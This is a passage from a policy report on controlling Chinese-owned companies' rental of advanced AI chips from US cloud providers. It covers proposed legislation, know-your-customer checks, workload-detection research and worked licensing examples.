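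| BIS's enforcement capacity | Hire more staff and collect reports from providers | Funding from Congress |

A license requirement for renting computing power in the United States would mainly affect ByteDance and its American suppliers. The suppliers could lose around $1.6 billion a year in rent if they did not resell the capacity. The government would also lose whatever it learns from having Chinese developers on American servers. BIS would need a transition period for existing contracts, as it did abroad.

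#### Chinese-owned data centers

Chinese companies can also own data centers in the United States. Rogelberg describes companies building campuses there through subsidiaries. According to C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026), China Telecom, a state-owned company under US sanctions, claims it still operates American data centers.

RASA would let BIS control access from Shanghai to such a site, because its definition depends on where the user and the chip are, not on who owns the chip. It would not cover the purchase of the chips, which is a sale inside the United States.

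RASA might not cover the subsidiary's own use of the chips either. US export law treats a company incorporated in the United States as a US person even if a Chinese parent owns it, so the subsidiary would not be a "foreign person" under the House bill. The Senate bill covers companies located or headquartered in China, which may not include a subsidiary in Virginia. The subsidiary's American staff could then train a model on site and send the weights to Shanghai. BIS had a control category for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed it.

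Congress could fix much of this by writing the headquarters test into RASA, so that a subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Restricting the purchase of the chips would be a bigger step, because export law does not normally regulate sales between two companies in the United States. It might also worry investors from other countries by showing that the US government can decide which foreign-owned businesses may buy American chips.

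#### Small, scattered and hidden customers

The overseas threshold does not limit how long customers can use the chips, so BIS could add a limit on chip hours per year. This would affect steady commercial users as well as developers, because a chatbot that runs all year can use as many chip hours as a large training run.

Tan warns that customers can also hide their total compute use by spreading training over several clusters. No provider can detect this alone, because it sees only its own contracts. Providers would have to report their larger Chinese customers to BIS, which could then add up each customer's rentals. BIS would receive a lot of commercial information about companies that have done nothing wrong, and that information would be useful to competitors if it leaked.

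Adding up rentals works only if BIS knows which customers are connected. Shell companies can conceal their owners, and a virtual private network can make a user in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore. The Affiliates Rule would cover some subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it until November 9, 2026, and the suspension could be extended. Even if the rule were in force, it wouldn't help a provider that can't identify a customer's owners.

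American shell companies are a particular problem because in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States from having to report their real owners to the government. A cloud provider in Texas therefore has to rely largely on what a new Delaware company chooses to tell it. BIS could make providers ask for proof of ownership, but they would have to ask every large customer because they can't tell in advance which ones are Chinese.

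#### Recommender systems

BIS created the recommender exemption by rule, so it can change it at any time. If BIS removed the exemption, ByteDance and Alibaba would need licenses for work that BIS considers a smaller threat. BIS could instead limit the exemption to systems that the cloud provider runs on the customer's behalf. The provider would then know that the chips were being used to recommend videos rather than to train a language model. But ByteDance would have to trust the provider with software that is central to its business, and it might prefer to apply for a license. BIS would face the same choice if it copied the overseas rule in the United States.

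#### Finished models

A Chinese company that can't rent chips might still pay to use an American model. It could have the model write code or do research, though it would not get a model of its own. Some developers already refuse such customers. Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services since September 2025, but that is its own policy, and other developers can choose differently.

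BIS could issue a rule restoring a control on exports of model weights. Controlling access to a model that stays on an American server is harder. The letter to Anthropic applied to "the sending or taking of the model out of the United States", and IAPS finds it unclear whether this includes answering questions from abroad, though Anthropic shut off access anyway.

The House version of RASA could settle the question, since it appears to cover software as a service (SaaS), in which customers use a finished program over the internet. IAPS warns that Congress should be careful about giving BIS this power, but sees an opportunity to set limits on it. BIS may restrict models even without the new power, as it has already restricted two under controls meant for military intelligence. Covering SaaS would, however, give BIS potential authority over a huge range of ordinary software, with the "serious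 risk" condition as the main limit.

#### Enforcement

Tan cites reviews by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as evidence that BIS is already overstretched by its work on hardware. Licensing rentals would add to that work because, unlike a one-time chip shipment, a rental can change every week after BIS approves it.

Export controls should still be easier to enforce at data centers in Virginia than in Johor, Malaysia. BIS can demand records from an American provider and visit its data center without a foreign government's permission. The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill, would also let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). But BIS staff would have to read those reports, and only Congress can fund more staff.

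### The main design choices

If Congress passed RASA, BIS would have to decide which users and chips to cover, where to set the threshold, and whether to require licenses or impose a ban. CSET and the Center for a New American Security set out two broad options in 2023, before the November 2026 rule.

CSET's Goal 1 was to control any cloud service that gives a user in China access to chips covered by the October 2022 controls. Its Goal 2 was to stop American providers from supplying any cloud service, on any chip, for military, security or intelligence purposes in China.

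CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), which summarizes the first part of the research, advises against a control on all entities in China (Goal 1) because it did not appear feasible and might have adverse consequences. One problem was that customers could move to foreign providers with no American staff, but this matters less now that BIS also controls the supply of chips to those providers.

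Goal 1 depends on where the user is, so it would not cover a Chinese company's office in Singapore. The headquarters test would cover that office, but it would also cover a Chinese-owned design studio in California, which is one reason to combine the test with a threshold.

Goal 2 avoids burdening most commercial users, but someone has to identify the dangerous ones. CSET considered it nearly impossible to be confident that any Chinese company is purely commercial. In a later CSET study of the Chinese military's AI contracts, cited in the letter that ARI published, close to three quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. A list of known military companies would therefore miss many suppliers, at least until they won their first contract.

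BIS could start with the chips it already restricts for export to China, which Tan suggests as a way to avoid affecting streaming, storage and other common cloud services. A threshold would also spare small customers. The obvious starting point would be the overseas threshold of 12 million TPP, because a large gap between the US and overseas limits would encourage companies to rent wherever the limit was higher.

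A ban would be simpler to enforce than a license requirement, and it would mean less work for officials and less uncertainty for providers. But a license requirement would let BIS approve harmless projects or attach conditions.

### A Chinese-owned company in Texas

Suppose a company in Austin wants to rent 5,000 B200s for a year from a data center near Dallas. The company is incorporated in Texas, but its parent is a Shenzhen retailer that wants to train a shopping assistant. Neither company is on a US restricted-party list, and engineers in Shenzhen will do most of the work over the internet.

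The chips total 180 million TPP (5,000 × 36,000), 15 times the overseas threshold. They equal about 12,500 H100e, enough to repeat V3's final training run in a little over nine days. At the rate implied by Datasection's contract, renting them would cost about $135 million a year. The operator can currently sign the rental contract without a license.

Suppose BIS copies the overseas rule for data centers in the United States, with the same headquarters test, threshold and case-by-case review. The operator has to apply for a license because the company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. If BIS approves, it can attach conditions, such as regular reports on how the chips are used. If it refuses, the company can still rent about 333 chips from this operator. It could get almost all of its 5,000 by renting 333 from each of 15 unconnected operators. Chips split up this way would work for running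 the finished assistant but not for training one large model.

An operator that ignored the requirement could face a civil fine of around $270 million, twice the value of the contract. But BIS could impose this rule on commercial rentals only if Congress gave it the authority, and the rule's reach would depend on RASA's wording. Under the House bill, the engineers in Shenzhen are foreign persons, so BIS could require a license for their access. If the retailer moved all the work to American staff in Austin, neither bill would clearly cover their access unless Congress added the headquarters test.

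Under a rule modeled on CSET's Goal 2, by contrast, the operator would need a license only if it knew of support for the Chinese military, security or intelligence services. Otherwise it could rent out 5,000 chips, or 50,000, even though the parent is Chinese.

Suppose the retailer then won a contract to analyze surveillance video for the Chinese police and wanted to train the software in Texas. If the operator knew about the police contract, it would need a license for this work even if the training used only a single chip. The copied overseas rule would not cover a job that small. If the retailer instead published its shopping assistant's weights and the police adapted them, the Goal 2 rule would probably not apply, because the operator had served only the retailer.

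BIS could adopt both rules, since one covers large amounts of compute and the other covers dangerous uses of any size. It could issue the rule on military, security and intelligence users under the authority Congress gave it in 2022. The retailer's 5,000 chips would still need no license until Congress passed RASA and BIS wrote regulations under it.

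## How a cloud provider could know who its customer is

The operator near Dallas could apply for a license only if it knew that its customer in Austin had a parent company in Shenzhen. Under a rule on military users, it would also have to know what the parent does. Providers need to know who owns their customers to estimate well how much compute they rent to Chinese companies.

The November 2026 rule gives operators abroad a reason to ask, but an operator in Virginia mainly has to check names against sanctions lists.

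### What providers already know

Providers collect a lot of information for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, drew on privacy policies and interviews with large and small providers to work out what a regulator could use:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
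| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the work would probably slow down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, with the same drawback |
| Code, training data and other content | Not normally, by design | Not applicable |

A provider therefore knows how much compute a customer uses much more reliably than it knows who the customer is.

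### The steps of a know-your-customer check

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of compute to run similar checks.

Egan and Heim suggested that cloud providers check customers whose compute use would reach a threshold, set at the total number of operations used to train a leading model, which at the time meant GPT-4. Customers who need that much compute usually negotiate a contract worth tens of millions of dollars with a sales team, so the provider can check them before the work begins. For customers who add capacity gradually, Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

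The provider then checks that the customer is a real company. It collects proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers, and compares them with government registers.

Finding the owners is harder. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, a person who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. This definition suits banks, which want to find the criminals behind shell companies, but it is poorly suited to the headquarters test. A large Chinese company with thousands of shareholders may have no individual owner with 25%, so a list of its beneficial owners might name only a few executives. To apply the headquarters test, a provider would also have to identify each company in the ownership chain up to the ultimate parent and find out where that parent has its head office.

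Commercial databases can help trace such chains of ownership. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends them for high-risk chip sales, and a cloud provider could use them in the same way. The paper rates these enhanced checks as moderately effective, meaning a sophisticated buyer could still get past them. The rating is a judgment rather than a test result, but a database clearly can't reveal an owner who isn't in its records.

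The customer also has to explain what it wants the compute for. The provider can compare this explanation with the customer's accounts, its line of business and the size of the order. Avellar and Grunewald consider this a weak check, because a front company can claim a business that would justify the order.

If the customer is a reseller, these checks may identify the wrong company. A provider that rented to a company like Megaspeed and checked only its direct customer would see a business in Singapore, not the Chinese companies using the chips. Egan and Heim therefore propose that providers investigate companies that sublease the compute. A provider could contractually require the reseller to check its own customers and pass on the results.

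Some facts call for a closer look:

- money from an unclear source
- directors with current positions at research institutions in a country of concern
- logins from such a country, or large amounts of data going there
- a request for far more compute than leading models normally need

None of these proves anything alone. A Singapore bank with a software team in Shanghai would have logins from China too.

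After approving a customer, the provider would watch for changes, such as an order too large for the stated project. It would keep records of whom it accepted and refused, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile defined by the government. It would not necessarily have to refuse the customers it reported, since Egan and Heim wanted to require a license only for companies on the Entity List.

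Customers can try to stay below a threshold by dividing their orders. Bank customers did this with cash after banks had to report transactions above $10,000, and the United States eventually made the practice itself a crime. Cloud providers could detect divided orders by comparing customer lists, although antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. Egan and Heim point to cryptographic methods that let two companies identify the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

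### Checking what the customer is doing

A provider can test part of a customer's story without opening its files. The simplest way is to estimate how much computing the customer has done:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used × seconds

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours used from its billing records, and the chips' peak speed from the manufacturer. It can measure the share of peak speed the chips achieved or assume a typical value. Multiplying these four numbers gives the total compute, which is an upper limit on the size of any single training run because the customer may have divided the compute among many jobs.

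Classifying a customer's work is harder. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to be recognizable because thousands of chips work at a fairly steady rate and exchange data with each other in regular patterns, but communicate little with the outside world. A chatbot, by contrast, constantly receives questions from users and sends answers. Heim and colleagues wrote that many providers already collect the measurements needed to tell these uses apart, because they use them to keep their services running well.

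One group of researchers used such data from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to train software that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, so their data were tidier than a commercial provider's would be.

Even 95% accuracy may be too low for reporting customers to the government. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs it should report, and its software misclassifies 5% of both the reportable runs and the other jobs. The software would flag 9 or 10 of the reportable runs and about 50 of the other jobs. If the provider reported every flagged job, about five out of six reports would be mistaken, so it would need to ask the customer for an explanation before reporting anything.

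Newer methods are more accurate, at least in the laboratory. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) measured the electricity drawn by a single H200 chip and distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy. An outside observer could measure this without relying on the chip's own reports, which an operator might fake. But the test covered only one chip, while a data center has thousands, often shared by several customers.

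Some customers will try to hide what they are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents detection software trained on more than 1,400 records, covering 93 different training jobs. The researchers had disguised 59 of those jobs as something else. Including disguised jobs prepares the software for uncooperative customers better than using ordinary jobs alone, although real customers may find other disguises.

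*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could become harder to separate as developers spend more compute on running and adapting models. This would be a problem for a rule that covers only training, but it matters less for the overseas rule, which counts both.

Classifiers of this kind can't show whom the work is for. Training a shopping assistant can look the same from outside as training a model to analyze surveillance video, and power measurements don't show who owns the company. Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove particular facts, such as which dataset they used, without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered these techniques unproven in commercial use.

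### Commerce's January 2024 proposal

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) and their foreign resellers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act rather than the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), so it didn't depend on whether renting a chip counted as an export.

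The proposal combined two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021, after attackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks in the SolarWinds hack. That order required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) says the effort stalled early in the Biden administration after industry objected. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI revived it and added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who train large models.

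Mayer Brown's *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024), a note from a law firm, explains the three main parts.

The first part of the rule would have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and verified who owned any company that opened an account. They would have kept this information for two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers would have needed their own customer identification programs. The Commerce Department could have exempted providers with good systems for detecting abuse, but only from this part of the rule.

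Providers would also have had to report transactions with foreign customers that could result in a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. They would have had 15 days to report, and the duty would have applied if they had reason to know about the training, even without proof. According to Allison and Triolo, the reports would have included the expected amount of compute, the training dates and the customer's security practices. Biden's order set the initial threshold for these models at 10²⁶ operations.

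Finally, Commerce could have used "special measures" to prohibit or restrict accounts for a named foreign person or a whole jurisdiction, but only if it had reasonable grounds to find a link to malicious cyber activity. Renting chips to train a commercial model would not have met that standard, so the rule would have revealed a lot about Chinese customers without blocking most of them.

Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024, but the Biden administration left office in January 2025 without issuing one. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his new term. This removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but left in place Trump's own 2021 order on identifying customers.

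### Objections to compulsory checks

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but they argue that their own scheme for identifying cloud customers would cost far less, because only a few customers of a few large providers would cross the threshold. This is convincing for a scheme limited to very large customers, but it doesn't apply to Commerce's proposal, which would have required providers to identify every foreign customer, including someone renting one small server for a website.

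Heim and colleagues note that critics also doubted whether identifying all foreign customers would stop hackers, and feared that it would drive business away from American providers. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for most customers and thorough ones for the largest. The threshold for thorough checks has to match the purpose of the rule. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations makes sense for finding the most powerful models, but many customers who matter for export controls would fall below it.

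Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron about risks to privacy and trade secrets and about American dominance in AI. Supporters answer that a provider can measure a customer's computing use from its billing records, without reading code or data. Heim and colleagues add that Europe's data protection law mostly protects people, not companies. But a list of owners contains people's home addresses and dates of birth, and a report on a planned training run could reveal a company's strategy. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. That might reassure France, but few in Washington would trust the Chinese government to report on ByteDance.

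### The Cloud Security Act

The Cloud Security Act, a more modest bill from June 2026, concerns voluntary reports to the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced it with Republican John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, and it went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Cloud Security Act*, 2026).

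The bill is needed because federal privacy law restricts what providers can reveal. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010), a company that offers remote computing to the public may not knowingly disclose the content it holds for customers, except in listed circumstances. The press release *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, says the law also generally bars providers from giving customer records to the government. A provider that reported a suspicious client could therefore be breaking the law.

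The law already allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so a provider could make consent a condition of renting a large cluster. It also allows disclosure in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, but a suspicious training run would rarely qualify. The bill would give providers a clearer right to report, including on customers who have not consented.

The bill's two sponsors describe it differently. Gottheimer says reporting would be voluntary. Moolenaar says in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that the bill will "require" cloud platforms to protect national security by "simply verifying the identity of their users". Gottheimer's description fits the official record better, because the bill's formal title refers to "exceptions for notifications" to the government and the bill amends the privacy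 law's exceptions.

Voluntary reporting could still be useful, since some American providers have turned Chinese customers away without having to. BIS might learn more from a single report by a large provider than from months of searching corporate records.

But a provider can report only what it has noticed, and the voluntary approach would not require it to look. It may also hesitate to report a customer who pays it $100 million a year. Even when US rules required banks to report, few complied while regulators did not enforce the rules, according to Egan and Heim. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp increase in reports.

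Voluntary reporting also depends on what counts as misuse. The operator near Dallas might see nothing to report, because its customer's rental is lawful. Voluntary reporting would work better alongside a law such as RASA, which could make some of these rentals illegal without a license.

### A Singapore company asks for 2,000 chips

Suppose a company in Singapore asks to rent 2,000 H100s from a cloud provider in Virginia for a year. It says it will build customer service software for banks in Southeast Asia. A holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns all its shares, and a technology company headquartered in Hangzhou owns the holding company. None of these three companies is on a US restricted-party list.

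The operator could check this customer more or less thoroughly:

| What the operator checks | What it finds | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details and sanctions lists | A Singapore company that can pay and is not under sanctions | Who owns it |
| Singapore's company register | The directors, and a shareholder in the British Virgin Islands | Who owns the shareholder |
| Ownership documents for the whole chain | An ultimate parent headquartered in Hangzhou | Who will use the chips, and for what |
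| Accounts and line of business | Twelve employees, no banking clients and little revenue | Whether this is a new business or a front |
| Subleases and login records | No subleases, and most engineers logging in from Hangzhou | What the engineers are working on |
| Chip use, power and network traffic | One job running on nearly all the chips for weeks, probably training | What the model is for |

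The third check is enough to decide the result under the headquarters test. If the operator were in Japan, a company supplying new chips for this customer would need a license once it knew about the parent. A supplier that checked only the company register would find an offshore shareholder with unknown owners, which is a good reason to investigate further. If the operator is in Virginia, it doesn't need a license to sign the contract, even if it knows everything in the table.

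A rule limited to military and security users would depend on the last three checks, which are less conclusive. The operator would know that a Chinese company was probably training a model and that its explanation was doubtful, but not whether the model was for banks or for the police. To find out, it would have to question the customer further or get information from the government.

The length of the contract affects which schemes would apply. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, a year's work comes to:

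2,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so it would trigger a full check under Egan and Heim's suggested threshold. It is only a quarter of the 10²⁶ that would have triggered a training report under the 2024 proposal, but the operator would still have had to identify the customer and its owners.

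Over a three-month contract, 2,000 H100s would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below both thresholds. Yet they could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about two months. A KYC scheme meant to support export controls would therefore need a lower threshold, or one based on the number and speed of the chips, as in the overseas rule.
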